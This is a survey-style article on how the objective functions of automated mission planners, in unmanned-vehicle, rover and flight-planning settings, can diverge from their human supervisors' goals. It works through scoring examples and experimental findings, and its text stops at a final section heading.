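# Goal misalignment between human supervisors and automated planners in time-critical operations

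## Supervising an automated planner when time is short

An automated planner is software that decides which tasks a team carries out, which vehicle or person takes each task, and when. It compares possible plans using a formula its designers wrote in advance and proposes the one with the best score. The operator, who supervises the planner and answers for the outcome, judges the same plans by what the mission needs at that moment, which may include things the formula omits or an order that arrived two minutes ago. Goal misalignment is a difference between what the operator wants and what the planner optimises that is large enough to change which plan is best. It can arise in air traffic control, rail operations, emergency response and military planning. Much of the research concerns unmanned aircraft, boats and ground robots, because one person may have to direct several of them while the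 situation keeps changing.

Engineers call this kind of work supervisory control. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, traced the term to the way a manager gives staff general directions, which they turn into detailed actions, and receives summaries of the results. They described the operator's work as a cycle of five steps. The operator plans, instructs the computer, monitors its execution and makes small adjustments, intervenes when the automatic course is no longer acceptable, and learns from the experience to plan better. Monitoring gives feedback almost at once, an intervention takes longer to show its effect, and lessons reach the next round of planning only after a long delay.

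In *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell describe the control of an unmanned aircraft as nested loops. The innermost loop keeps the aircraft flying, the next one navigates, and the outermost manages the mission and its sensors or weapons. If an inner loop fails, the outer ones fail with it. A person who has to fly one aircraft by hand has little attention left for anything else, so one operator can run several aircraft only if software does the flying. Automating the innermost loop causes no conflict over goals, since everybody wants the aircraft to stay up. Conflict starts when software also takes over part of the outermost loop, which requires setting priorities.

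Practice is moving toward one person supervising several vehicles, though US civil rules still limit one person to one small unmanned aircraft at a time without a waiver, according to *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating mission-critical operations. *GURU* also describes CODE, a programme of the US military research agency DARPA, in which one mission commander supervised several cooperating aircraft, in some trials with communications off and GPS unavailable. In November 2026 the US Department of War announced progress on software that lets one operator direct a mixed fleet of unmanned vehicles (Newsroom America, *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets*, 2026). In a simpler version already in use at the front in Ukraine, the operator marks an area on a map, the system calculates routes for the whole group, and the operator takes manual control only in the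 final minutes (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, *Multi-drone control*, 2026).

### How a planner scores plans

A planner takes in a list of tasks, usually with places and priorities, and a list of vehicles with their positions, fuel and sensors. It also holds limits that no plan may break, such as returning to base before the fuel runs out, and predictions about things like travel times. From these it builds candidate plans and ranks them with an objective function, the formula that turns a plan into a score. A common form is a weighted sum:

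score = w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + … + wₙqₙ

Each q is a quantity the designers could measure, such as the share of an area that the vehicles will search. Each w is a weight that sets how much the corresponding q counts.

An invented example shows how the weights on searching and tracking determine which plan is best. Plan A searches 80% of an area and tracks 30% of the known targets, while plan B searches 50% and tracks 80%. With a weight of 1.0 on searching and 0.5 on tracking, plan A scores 0.95 and plan B 0.90, so the planner proposes A. An order then gives tracking priority, and the operator's weights become 0.5 for searching and 1.0 for tracking. Plan A now scores 0.70 and plan B 1.05. A planner that still uses the old weights proposes A, and the loss, meaning how far its choice falls short of the best available plan by the operator's own goals, is 0.35. A smaller disagreement may cause no loss.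 If the operator's weight on tracking were 0.55 instead of 0.5, plan A would still be best, because with searching held at 1.0, plan B scores higher only when the weight on tracking passes 0.6.

Operators seldom have such numbers in mind. Sheridan and Hennessy observed that a system usually has as many objective functions as people, and that people can state them only in loose, verbal terms. The planner's formula is therefore someone's translation of a goal, made before the mission.

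When there is time, people can check that translation. A planning team working hours or days ahead can notice that a proposed plan ignores something, change the formula and run it again. *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm* (Clare, Cummings and colleagues, 2012) reviewed a preplanning study in which a single search by the algorithm took 20 to 30 seconds and the whole planning process could take up to 15 minutes. During replanning, when the team makes a new plan while still carrying out the old one, tasks appear and vanish, targets move, and the time for a decision may shrink to seconds. *Modeling Real-Time Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Unmanned Vehicles* (Clare, 2013) used "real time" to mean that operator and planner together must produce and approve plans fast enough to change a mission already under way. This sense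 suits the subject here and is looser than the one in computer science, which implies a hard deadline.

Automated planners often compute a new plan quickly. *HECTOR* (2026) describes a system for supervising robot fleets in which the operator can add, cancel or reprioritize tasks during the mission. Over 12 replanning events in one trial, the planner took 0.36 seconds on average and 0.87 at most. At that speed the bottleneck is the operator, who has to work out what has changed between two plans and whether the change is good, usually with other work waiting.

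Time pressure also limits the planner. Clare explains that when many tasks must be assigned to different kinds of vehicles, an algorithm probably cannot find the optimal plan in a reasonable time. Fast planners therefore produce plans that are good but not necessarily optimal. Even with exactly the right objective function, a planner may miss the plan that scores highest on it.

### The OPS-USERS test bed

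One concrete example is OPS-USERS (Onboard Planning System for Unmanned Vehicles Supporting Expeditionary Reconnaissance and Surveillance), a system built by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Aurora Flight Sciences. It is mainly a simulation, but operators have also used its displays to control small real vehicles. One operator supervises four vehicles: a fixed-wing aircraft, a rotary-wing aircraft, a boat, and an armed fixed-wing aircraft. The vehicles search an area for moving targets, track the ones they find, and destroy the hostile ones when orders allow it.

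Those orders, the rules of engagement, set priorities and forbid certain actions. They reach the operator as chat messages and may change during a mission. One message might make searching the priority and forbid strikes, and another ten minutes later might require the team to keep track of every target it has found.

Only the operator may identify a target or approve a weapon launch. The planner handles refuelling on its own. The two have to work together on everything else, because the operator cannot send a particular vehicle to a particular place and the planner cannot put a new overall plan into effect without the operator's approval. The operator decides which tasks go into the plan, and the vehicles divide those tasks among themselves.

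The vehicles divide tasks among themselves by bidding, using the consensus-based bundle algorithm (CBBA), which Choi, Brunet and How (2009) introduced in *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation*. The algorithm alternates between two phases. In the first, each vehicle picks the set of tasks that would earn it the highest reward and bids on each one. Its bid is the amount the task would add to the score of its own plan. If a tracking task would raise one vehicle's score from 10 to 13, that vehicle bids 3. A vehicle already close to the target might go from 8 to 13 and bid 5. In the second phase, neighbouring vehicles exchange bids, and the highest bidder keeps the task. The phases repeat until no assignments change.

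Choi and colleagues proved that, under reasonable assumptions about the scoring, this process always ends with no two vehicles holding the same task, and that the result cannot fall below a known worst case. *Grouping Auction-Consensus Algorithm for Decentralized Task Allocation in Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) treats the algorithm as a widely adopted baseline. But the worst-case guarantee applies only to the score. Bids are differences in score, so anything the scoring leaves out does not affect which vehicle goes where.

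The original test bed had a fixed objective function. It rewarded plans for assigning more tasks, weighted by priority, and for keeping switching times low, which it calculated from the vehicles' expected arrival times at their tasks. Clare and colleagues later built a version that let operators change what the objective function rewarded.

When a vehicle on a search path passes over a target, the system alerts the operator, who looks at the sensor image, marks the target as hostile, unknown or friendly, and gives it a high, medium or low priority. If the operator marks it hostile, the system creates a tracking task and a task to neutralise the target, which only the armed aircraft can perform (Cummings, How and colleagues, 2011, *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*). Vehicles tracking a target return to it at intervals that depend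 on how fast its position becomes uncertain, which frees them for other work in between.

The new tasks change which plans are best, so the planner computes again. For four vehicles and ten tasks this takes less than a second, and the system can typically offer a new plan about every ten seconds. In the version that Clare and colleagues used, the system alerts the operator with a flashing green button and a sound only when a new plan scores at least 5% better than the current one. An earlier version required a 10% improvement.

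Pressing the button opens a comparison screen with three shapes: grey for the current plan, green for the proposed one, and blue for a working copy the operator can edit. Each shape shows roughly how much of the map the vehicles will search and what percentage of high-, medium- and low-priority tasks the plan includes. If a task the operator wants is missing, the operator can drag it into the working copy, and the planner tries to fit it in. Sometimes it can't, because time or fuel is short or other tasks have higher priority, and the task drops back out. The operator then accepts a plan or cancels and keeps the current one. Accepting a plan sends the task list to the vehicles and starts the bidding, but the strike needs a separate approval.

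The planner calculates the 5% in this cycle using its own objective function. In the invented case above, a team flying plan A would get no prompt to switch to plan B after the order changed, because B still scores lower on the old weights. Operators can open the comparison screen at any time, but they have to think of it themselves.

### Wrong goal, wrong world model, malfunction

Planners of this kind are brittle, meaning they fail in situations that depend on factors their designers left out. Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997), in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*, attributed this to designers' inability to foresee every situation in which people will use the system. They wrote that the usual safeguard is to keep a person in the loop. In a 2011 roadmap quoted by Clare, the US Department of Defense similarly warned that algorithms that excel at the problems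 they were built for may "fail, and fail badly" on others.

Clare's examples of events that a planner fails to anticipate are weather changes, vehicle failures, unexpected target movements and new mission objectives. The first three are information the planner lacks, but a new objective changes what counts as a good plan, even if every fact stays the same.

A diagram in Clare's thesis shows the real world, the engineer's model of it inside the planner, and the operator's model, with a gap between each pair. The diagram is about models of the world, and Clare treats mismatched goals as a separate problem, but it can cover both if the planner's model is split into two parts. One part describes the world, including vehicle speeds, fuel use and where targets are likely to go. The other is the objective function. Events can prove the description wrong but not the weights in the objective function,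 because those weights express preferences, such as how much searching matters relative to tracking. A wrong world model is therefore a gap between the planner and the real world, while a wrong goal is a gap between the planner and the operator.

OPS-USERS can illustrate each of these problems. Its planner assumes that targets do not react to the vehicles searching for them, and it uses a target speed that someone estimated before the mission. If targets flee when they hear an aircraft, the planner will search the wrong places even though it is pursuing the operator's goal. A better model of target movement would fix this. The goal itself is wrong if new rules of engagement give priority to tracking but the objective function still favours the number of tasks assigned. Better predictions would not help then, because the planner would use them to pursue the old goal more efficiently. In a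 malfunction, the system departs from its own design and somebody has to repair it. For example, a processor on one vehicle might hang, leaving the vehicle flying a plan that the others have dropped.

Sheridan and Hennessy made a similar distinction for human error. A poor decision may come from overlooking an available action, misunderstanding the state of the system, or misreading which goals apply, and each needs a different remedy. For example, a better diagnostic display helps an operator who misunderstands the system's state, but not one who doesn't know which of two conflicting goals should take priority.

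To tell these cases apart, an investigator can first check whether the planner did what its design specifies, given the data it had. If it did not, it malfunctioned. If it did, the investigator can check whether its data and predictions were right. The goal is at fault only if they were right and an operator with the same facts would still choose another available plan. The operator must have the same facts because operators can have wrong world models too. The investigator also needs to rule out a separate problem, that the planner searched too briefly to find its own best plan. Some cases remain ambiguous. A planner that ignores weather may lack a forecast, or it may have one and give no weight to keeping aircraft out of storms.

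Operators rarely have the time or information to work out why a planner is behaving unexpectedly. One participant in Clare and colleagues' experiment complained that the planner would not assign tasks while some vehicles seemed idle. This could have been caused by a software fault, a mistaken fuel estimate that put the tasks out of reach, or an objective function that gave those tasks too little value. The planner may also have been right, if the vehicles were about to refuel. Participants had about 45 minutes to learn the system, and Clare and colleagues thought they probably did not know all the variables and constraints behind its plans.

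## How the planner's goals come to differ from the operator's

Experts who tried out planners for the US Navy reported similar trouble some years before the OPS-USERS experiments. The Navy's Intelligent Autonomy programme was developing software to plan and execute missions for unmanned vehicles from goals a person specified. The experts sometimes questioned the software's plans, and found it hard to describe a mission in the form it required or to understand why it planned as it did. *Human-Automation Collaboration in Dynamic Mission Planning* (Linegang, Stoner and colleagues, 2006) attributes these difficulties to the operator and the planner monitoring the same mission but measuring it against different goals.

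### Explicit, implicit and pre-programmed goals

The model comes from control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with self-correcting systems such as thermostats. A thermostat compares a room's temperature with the temperature someone has set, and the difference, which engineers call the error, determines whether the heating comes on. In the model, two such comparisons run at once during a mission, one in the operator's head and one in the planner.

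A mission starts when the operator gives the planner goals and constraints. The planner generates actions to meet them, and the vehicles carry out those actions unless the operator steps in. From then on, both operator and planner monitor the environment for an error large enough to call for a change of plan. Both check the explicit goals, which the operator has told the planner, such as identifying threats in a region. The operator also checks implicit goals, which the operator holds but has not stated, such as not alerting the enemy. The planner also checks pre-programmed goals, which the designers built in, such as saving fuel. In rough form:

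operator's error = shortfall on explicit goals + shortfall on implicit goals

planner's error = shortfall on explicit goals + shortfall on pre-programmed goals

Suppose an operator asks for pictures of a harbour. The shortest route passes a coastal radar, and a detour around the radar burns more fuel. The planner sends the aircraft by the short route, which does well on its measures because the pictures will arrive and fuel use is low. The operator sees that the enemy is about to discover the mission and forces the detour. This fixes the operator's problem but raises fuel use, which makes the plan worse by the planner's measures, so the short route scores best again at the next replanning. Linegang and colleagues expected the mismatch to grow in this way, because the planner keeps optimising for one set of goals while the operator keeps responding to another.

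The conflict grows only if both sides keep acting. If the planner treats the detour as a fixed constraint, the conflict ends after one correction. There may also be no conflict, because a pre-programmed goal can coincide with one of the operator's implicit goals. On a long patrol far from base, the operator probably wants to save fuel too. A planner could therefore run for months on missions that happen to suit its built-in goals, without anyone noticing that nobody agreed on them.

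Linegang and colleagues analyzed surveillance missions in coastal waters, which they found to have three competing purposes: gathering intelligence, keeping the vehicles safe and staying secret. Gathering intelligence requires moving closer to the enemy, while the other two purposes favor staying away. An operator might begin by telling the planner to cross neither the line where the enemy could detect a vehicle nor the line where the vehicle could come to harm. Later in the mission, the operator might be willing to cross the detection line but not the other, while the planner may keep routing vehicles around both. Linegang and colleagues used the case to argue for displays that show the two lines separately. The case also complicates their own scheme, because the goal that causes the trouble is an explicit limit, which the operator stated without saying how firm it was.

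Planners that take instructions in ordinary language widen this gap. *OrchVis* (2025), a paper on supervising teams of AI agents, says that mismatches between the goal a person intended and the goal an agent inferred are common, and attributes them to vague instructions and drift in the model's interpretation. The experts using the Navy's software had to translate their goals themselves, which they found difficult. If software does the translating, its version of an explicit goal can differ from what the operator meant. For example, "Keep an eye on the northern boats" might mean continuous tracking or a visit every ten minutes.

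The evidence for the 2006 model is thin. It rests on experience from the Navy programme, and Linegang and colleagues did not run an experiment that measured goal conflict. They showed prototype displays to several groups of experts, whose comments partly contradicted each other. They then interpreted the comments using the model, which predicted that experts would be harsher on features connected with pre-programmed goals, so the team planned to withhold judgment on some of that criticism. That may have been sensible for design, but it makes the comments a weak test of the model.

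### When a difference in goals costs something

The model explains how goals can differ but puts no price on the difference. Loss, which the earlier example introduced, does. If U(p) is the score of plan p by the operator's goals, then

loss = U(best available plan) − U(plan the planner chooses)

Loss is never negative. It is zero whenever no option is better than the planner's choice by the operator's goals, however the planner reached it.

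In another invented example with two new plans, the weights this time add up to 1. The planner gives coverage (the share of the area searched) a weight of 0.8 and tracking a weight of 0.2. The operator's weights are the reverse.

| | Coverage | Tracking | Planner's score | Operator's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.78 | 0.42 |
| Plan B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.82 |

The planner chooses plan A, but the operator would have chosen plan B, so the loss is 0.82 − 0.42 = 0.40. A smaller difference in weights can cause no loss. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, the planner scores A at 0.54 and B at 0.74, so it chooses B, as the operator would.

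With a weight of w on coverage and 1 − w on tracking, plan A scores 0.3 + 0.6w and plan B scores 0.9 − 0.4w. Plan A's score minus plan B's is w − 0.6, so the choice switches from B to A when the coverage weight rises above 0.6.

This makes the distance between two sets of weights a poor guide to the damage. A planner with a coverage weight of 0.59 causes this operator no loss, although the operator's own weight is 0.2. At 0.61 the loss is 0.40, and it stays there up to a weight of 1. The jump is so abrupt because there are only two plans. If there were also a compromise that scored 0.75 on coverage and 0.7 on tracking, the planner at 0.61 would pick it. The operator values that plan at 0.71, so the loss would be 0.11. Planners with many candidate plans will often have intermediate options, so a moderate error in the weights may cause only a small loss. But that depends on which plans the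 situation allows, and neither the designers nor the operator can be sure of that beforehand.

The categories of Linegang and colleagues can be described with the same weights. An implicit goal has a weight for the operator but a weight of zero in the planner, while a pre-programmed goal that the operator does not share has a weight only in the planner.

### Changed orders and unchanged weights

A planner can also start with exactly the right weights and lose them when the orders change. Clare and colleagues built this into their experiment. In one type of mission, which lasted 20 minutes, participants received new rules of engagement every five minutes:

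| Minute | Top priority | Other instructions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cover as much area as possible to find new targets | Tracking is low priority; destroy nothing |
| 5 | Search the southeast and southwest quadrants | Track known targets second; destroy nothing |
| 10 | Track all targets closely and lose none | Save fuel second; destroy hostile targets third |
| 15 | Destroy all hostile targets | None |

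One setting of their planner gave priority to area coverage. Under this setting, the vehicles ignored any search tasks the operator had created and stopped actively tracking known targets so they could explore. This behavior matches the orders at minute 0. If the setting stays in place at minute 5, the vehicles ignore the operator's search tasks in the two quadrants, and by minute 10 they are neglecting targets that the operator must not lose. In terms of plans A and B, the operator's coverage weight has fallen from 0.8 to 0.2 and the loss has risen from zero to 0.40, although nothing has malfunctioned and every number inside the planner has stayed the same.

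The orders also show that the type of a goal can change within minutes. Saving fuel is the standard example of a pre-programmed goal, but at minute 10 it becomes an explicit second priority. A designer who had removed fuel saving from the objective function to avoid conflict with operators would then have created a new conflict.

The planner's goals can drift from the operator's without a new order. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a delivery company that sends a driver out with a truckload of goods before bad weather closes the road. The company still wants cheap and timely deliveries, but its instruction to the driver no longer serves that aim and has to be replaced. The same could happen to a team tracking boats to protect a convoy. Once the convoy has docked, the tracking has no purpose, but the planner still gives it as much weight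 as before. The operator may not notice either, because no one has sent word of a change.

Misalignment can also arise because the operator is out of date. If headquarters sent new rules of engagement directly to the planner, and the operator had not yet read them, the planner's weights would suit the mission but not match the operator's priorities. This would still be goal misalignment, since the two would rank the plans differently, but adjusting the planner to match the operator would make its plans worse for the mission.

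### An adequate plan now or the best plan later

Clare reviewed earlier computer models of one person controlling several unmanned vehicles and found that none of them represented how well the operator's and planner's goals matched. He described two main ways the goals can differ. First, the operator and planner can have different objective functions, including when the operator's standard is subjective or keeps changing. All the examples so far are of this kind. Second, the planner may search for the best plan while the operator settles for one that is good enough, which the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing.

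The planner's goals can differ from the operator's even if they agree on every weight. For example, while a boat is escaping, a planner might find a plan worth 0.74 after two seconds and the best plan, worth 0.80, after 30. If each second of delay reduces the value of any plan by 0.01, the first plan is worth 0.72 when it arrives and the best one 0.50. An objective function that scores only the finished plans, without counting the delay, would rank the later plan higher.

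In principle, designers could include a penalty for the delay, and the disagreement would become an ordinary difference in weights. But how much a second matters depends on what else is happening, including how much other work the operator has, and a planner may have no data on that.

Even if the planner needs only seconds, the operator has to compare the plans. An operator who already has an adequate plan may see little point in studying one that scores 5% better, particularly when there is a target to identify.

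Some planners satisfice too. NASA's MAPGEN helped ground staff plan each day's activities for the two rovers that landed on Mars in 2004. Bresina, Jónsson and colleagues explain in *Mixed-Initiative Planning in MAPGEN* that they gave up the guarantee of finding a complete plan whenever one existed, because MAPGEN had to return control to the operator quickly. MAPGEN limited the search effort for each activity according to its priority, and left out any activity that would take more effort to fit in. It could therefore omit an observation that was feasible and that a scientist badly wanted, because the observation was hard to schedule. Here the planner settles for less than the operator would, which is the reverse of the case Clare describes.

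### Why the objective function stays incomplete

The rover team's experience suggests that a planner's goals can differ from the operator's even when the planner is carefully designed. The team had expert staff, a planner built for their mission, and far more time than the operator of a drone fleet. Ground operations for each Martian day had 19.5 hours, although activity planning was only one step in that. Bresina and colleagues still judged it infeasible to encode everything that made a plan good.

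Scientists deliberately requested more observations than a rover could carry out, so that none of its resources would go to waste. Some requests always had to be cut, and the scientists preferred some combinations of cuts to others. Other preferences concerned the plan as a whole, such as whether its pattern of resource use over the day was acceptable and how complicated it would be to turn into commands. MAPGEN's fully automatic planning function produced plans that were close to optimal in the number of observations but often did badly on the preferences that nobody had encoded.

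Operators rarely used that function, partly because they had to explain the plan to other people, and a plan that arrived all at once was difficult to explain. Their low use of it is therefore an imprecise measure of how far the goals differed. They usually added a few observations at a time and checked the result as they went. Some of the scientists' intentions fit into formal rules, such as that several measurements of atmospheric haze should be at least 30 minutes apart. But these rules could change from day to day in ways nobody foresaw, so the team built a separate editor for entering them.

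Clare and colleagues cite work by Howe and colleagues on a scheduler for the US Air Force's satellite control network. Howe and colleagues argued that a person's complete objective function is difficult to write in advance, because people probably evaluate plans in non-linear ways and because the algorithm lacks some of the information it would need.

Plans A and B show why non-linearity matters. Suppose the only compromise scores 0.68 on coverage and 0.58 on tracking, and the operator insists on at least 0.55 for each. Plan A fails on tracking and plan B fails on coverage, so only the compromise is acceptable. But a planner using a weighted sum will never choose it, whatever the weights. The compromise comes closest to winning at a coverage weight of 0.6, where it scores 0.64 against 0.66 for both A and B. Plan A beats it at higher weights and plan B at lower ones. Setting a minimum for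 each quantity would express what the operator wants, but somebody has to know that the operator has such minimums and what they are.

The quantities a planner scores often stand in for something harder to measure. In the planner of Clare and colleagues, the tracking score was the share of known targets that the plan assigned a vehicle to track. The order at minute 10 was not to lose any targets, but a plan could assign every target and still lose one between visits. Chin and colleagues give an everyday parallel, in which a company rewards drivers for deliveries but counts barcode scans at the address, so a driver can scan a parcel and keep it. A planner can exploit a similar gap without any motive to cheat, because a search for the highest score favours plans that raise the count, whether or not they help with what the count was supposed to represent.

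*HECTOR*'s built-in objective is to minimise the average time between a mission's release and its completion. This seems reasonable for disaster relief or surveillance, but a plain average counts all missions equally. If one plan finishes a rescue in 10 minutes and a survey in 30, and another finishes the rescue in 25 and the survey in 13, the averages are 20 and 19 minutes. The planner therefore chooses the second plan, even though the rescue takes 15 minutes longer. Operators can make an implicit goal explicit by sending a priority update, which the planner must satisfy, but they have to notice the problem first, and the update doesn't change the built-in objective.

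Asking operators for better numbers before the mission would only partly help. Clare and colleagues describe a study by Hanson and colleagues in which operators who worked with an algorithm to schedule several unmanned aircraft tended to think about overall goals and tactical objectives rather than numerical optimisation. They add that it may be difficult to represent what is optimal in uncertain, changing conditions with any single, fixed objective function.

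### Several people and several levels

The rover operators' goals for a plan depended partly on what they expected other people to want from it. They had to present each plan at a meeting where scientists and mission specialists criticised it, and the plan went ahead only if the meeting accepted it. The operators had to understand the plan, defend it and sign off on it.

When the people a planner serves disagree about priorities, no choice of weights can satisfy them all. Suppose a search coordinator puts a weight of 0.8 on coverage and 0.2 on tracking, and a commander does the reverse. Under plan A, the coordinator loses nothing and the commander loses 0.40. Under plan B, the coordinator loses 0.20 and the commander loses nothing. A planner with equal weights would choose B because its total loss is smaller. But adding the losses only makes sense if a point on the coordinator's scale is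 worth the same as a point on the commander's, which is not guaranteed.

*Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents* (Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) proposes a score for misalignment in a group of people and AI systems, calculated separately for each problem area. For every pair in the group, the probability that the two parties' goals conflict is multiplied by the geometric mean of the area's importance to each. The average over all pairs is the group's misalignment in that area. In the paper's example of a shopper, a retailer and the retailer's recommendation software, the score is 0.09 for groceries, where all three benefit from a quick order, and 0.42 for household goods, where the software promotes impulse purchases that the shopper wants to avoid. The inputs are illustrative, but scoring areas separately is also useful for an operator and a planner, who might agree almost completely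 about searching and hardly at all about when to prepare a strike.

Under this formula, if one party gives an area no weight, the geometric mean is zero and that pair adds nothing to the score. The score would therefore not capture the conflict over implicit goals that Linegang and colleagues described, because it would count a planner that ignores secrecy as perfectly aligned on secrecy with an operator who cares about it a great deal. The score works better for parties who want incompatible things than for a planner that is indifferent. Kierans and colleagues also acknowledge that their model describes a single moment, although an analyst can repeat it over time, and that it leaves out hierarchy and power. That omission matters in a military team, where a commander's order is not just one preference among several.

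Chin and colleagues base their account on a hierarchy of goals, from long-term strategic goals through tactical ones to routine operational ones, with each level serving the one above. Two goals are aligned if pursuing one helps to achieve the other, and misaligned if pursuing one puts the other at risk. The paper is conceptual and relies mainly on everyday examples, so it does not show how often each problem occurs, but it does cover several situations that the 2006 model leaves out.

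Two parties can disagree at different levels. In the harbour example, saving fuel conflicts with avoiding radar, but the designers probably included fuel because they wanted vehicles to stay available. The operator wants that too, and a vehicle that the enemy shoots down is not available either. The designers and the operator may therefore share a higher goal and differ only over what serves it on this mission. The model of Linegang and colleagues does not distinguish this from a disagreement about the mission's purpose.

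Chin and colleagues also describe horizontal misalignment, in which two parties at the same level serve the same higher goal but work against each other. Their example is a company where one manager dismisses staff to cut costs while another hires staff to raise output. The same could happen to two operators with separate fleets if one planner sends aircraft to search a strait while the other sends a boat through it that is meant to pass unnoticed. Each plan can be exactly what its own operator wants, so neither operator would find an error by checking the planner against the goals for their own fleet. The conflict also would not appear in a model with one operator and one planner.

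Goals can also conflict across time. In another of their examples, a farmer who eats all the stored grain during a famine meets today's need but loses the next harvest. For planners, the equivalent problem is how far ahead they plan, which Clare lists among the assumptions designers sometimes have to make. A planner that plans ten minutes ahead may use fuel for searching that the vehicles will need for tracking at minute 15. Even if its weights match the operator's exactly, the plan will be wrong because the planner never scores the later part of the mission. The bidding algorithm in OPS-USERS reduces the problem by assigning each vehicle a set of tasks instead of only the next one.

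Other parts of the newer account add less. Chin and colleagues describe a chef and an assistant who both salt the food because neither knows what the other intends. They call this articulation failure, and it is close to the older idea of an implicit goal. But they draw a useful distinction between remedies. People can change the goals they set for their own tools at will, but not another person's goals. Fixing a mismatch between an operator and a planner may only require changing a number, if somebody notices the mismatch and the software allows the change. If the coordinator and the commander disagree, they have to settle it between themselves or take it to someone with authority over both, and they may not have time in a mission where orders change every five minutes.

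## What experiments show about plan quality when goals differ

Experimenters seldom know how much weight an operator gives each goal, so they usually compare plans on measures they chose themselves, such as flight time or the number of targets found. A planner can score badly on these measures because it pursues the wrong goal, uses incorrect information, or doesn't plan far enough ahead. Incorrect information explains several of the clearest failures, while failures caused by goals alone are harder to find.

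### Flight plans and uncertain forecasts

Airline pilots often have to change route in flight because of storms, traffic or mechanical trouble. They want to arrive on time, save fuel, stay safe and keep passengers comfortable, and these aims can conflict. In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) gave 30 airline pilots four such problems to solve with planning software. Ten pilots sketched routes on a map while the computer worked out altitudes, fuel and arrival times. Another ten could also set limits on turbulence and precipitation and ask for the shortest route within them. For the remaining ten, the computer also proposed a new route at the start of each case, using default limits of no turbulence and no precipitation.

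In the first case, a line of thunderstorms blocked the planned route. One pilot who was sketching drew two detours, one to the north and one to the south. He adjusted the southern one because the storm might move further south than forecast, then chose the northern one because it was shorter.

The planner treated forecasts as fact, which led it to propose a poor route in the third case. Layton and colleagues included that case to test whether pilots who received the proposal automatically would fail to apply what they knew about forecasts. Smith, McCoy and colleagues reported on the same experiment in *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*. They found that one of the three designs caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor change of route. Only ten pilots used each design, so the ratio must be based on small numbers, perhaps four pilots against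 one. But these pilots averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying and had the weather data in front of them.

A computer's suggestion can also improve a plan. In the second case, headwinds made a southern detour inefficient, and Layton and colleagues expected that some pilots who sketched their own routes might overlook the winds. An identical experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, the ground staff who help plan flights, examined when suggestions help and when they harm (*Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*).

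The poor route in the third case came from the planner's model of the world, which had no room for a wrong forecast. But errors of this kind are easy to confuse with a disagreement about goals. Suppose a route through a gap between two storms saves 10 minutes if the gap stays open, as forecast, and costs 40 minutes if it closes. A planner that treats the forecast as certain counts on saving 10 minutes. If the gap closes with probability p, the expected saving is

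10(1 − p) − 40p = 10 − 50p

which is negative once p exceeds 0.2. A pilot who puts the probability at 0.3 will avoid the gap in order to save time, which is also the planner's aim. Another pilot might put it at 0.1, which leaves an expected saving of 5 minutes, and still avoid the gap because passengers would have a frightening ride if it closed. Giving the planner probabilities would resolve the disagreement with the pilot who doubts the forecast, but not with the one who worries about the ride.

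### Whose goals the score reflects

Attitudes to risk also mattered in an experiment by Forest and colleagues (2007), in which six people planned missions for several aircraft using interfaces that gave them different amounts of control over the planner. Their plans scored best on the measures in the instructions when they used the interface without adjustable weights. But they preferred the interface that gave them the most control, and they applied their own risk criteria.

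Six people are too few to rank interfaces, but the study shows why scores need careful interpretation. Suppose the instructed measures give plan X a score of 0.90 and plan Y a score of 0.80, and that X passes close to an air defence site. A participant who takes that risk into account might value X at 0.60 and Y at 0.75. If the participant chooses Y, the experimenter records a loss of 0.10. With the participant's own weights, the same formula would give no loss for choosing Y and a loss of 0.15 for choosing X.

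Which loss matters depends on who had the authority to set the goals. If the instructions represented a commander's orders, participants who added their own risk limits were replacing the commander's judgment with their own. If the designers had left risk out because it was hard to measure, the participants were making up for a gap in the objective function. Experimenters cannot distinguish these explanations using the instructed score alone. They would also have to ask participants how they ranked the plans and why.

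### Rules of thumb on an aircraft carrier

When a planner does badly on a measure close to its own objective, the result is easier to interpret because a difference in goals is unlikely to explain it. *Designing an Interactive Local and Global Decision Support System* (Ryan, Cummings and colleagues, 2011) reports such a result from simulations of an aircraft carrier's deck, which tested a planner for aircraft, ground vehicles and crew. The operator ranks four groups by importance: aircraft in the air, aircraft on deck, crew, and support vehicles. The ranking sets the weights in a measure based on the total time that activities take, and the planner looks for the schedule that minimizes this measure.

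Ryan and colleagues compared schedules made with the planner against schedules made by hand using expert rules of thumb. They had developed nine such rules by interviewing naval personnel. They tested each method in 30 simulated trials per scenario.

In the simpler scenario, one of the catapults that launch aircraft failed during operations, so the remaining aircraft had to use the other catapults. Handling the failure called for four of the nine rules. The mission finished sooner under the hand-made schedules than under the planner's, and the hand-made schedules did better on a measure of collision avoidance.

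The planner lost because its world model was wrong about how catapults work. When a crew member crosses a warning boundary around a catapult, the catapult shuts down until that person leaves, usually moments later. The planner treated the shutdown as permanent and produced a schedule that ignored the catapult. The expert rules are based on the assumption that the person will soon move on. Ranking the four groups differently would not have corrected this error.

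In the other scenario, several aircraft, one with a fuel leak and another with a hydraulic failure, were returning to land on the same strip. This scenario called for five rules. The planner's schedules finished sooner by a modest margin. They also did better on collision avoidance, a result right at the threshold for statistical significance. That surprised Ryan and colleagues, because few aircraft are on deck during landings. They thought it was probably a side effect of the algorithm's landing order. The objective function, as they describe it, doesn't reward keeping vehicles apart, so the planner could have either improved or worsened collision avoidance, and it did better in this scenario and worse in the other.

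Ryan and colleagues concluded that rules of thumb work very well in simple cases and that planners may do better as operations become more complex. Two scenarios are weak support for this, particularly because one involved launches and the other landings. The planner might have outperformed the rules in the launch scenario too if it had accounted for the fact that a blocked catapult soon reopens. The 30 trials were repeated runs of a simulation, so they reveal little about how much experienced officers would differ from one another. The results were also preliminary, and the team had not yet analysed a third scenario that required seven of the rules.

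### Where human guidance helped

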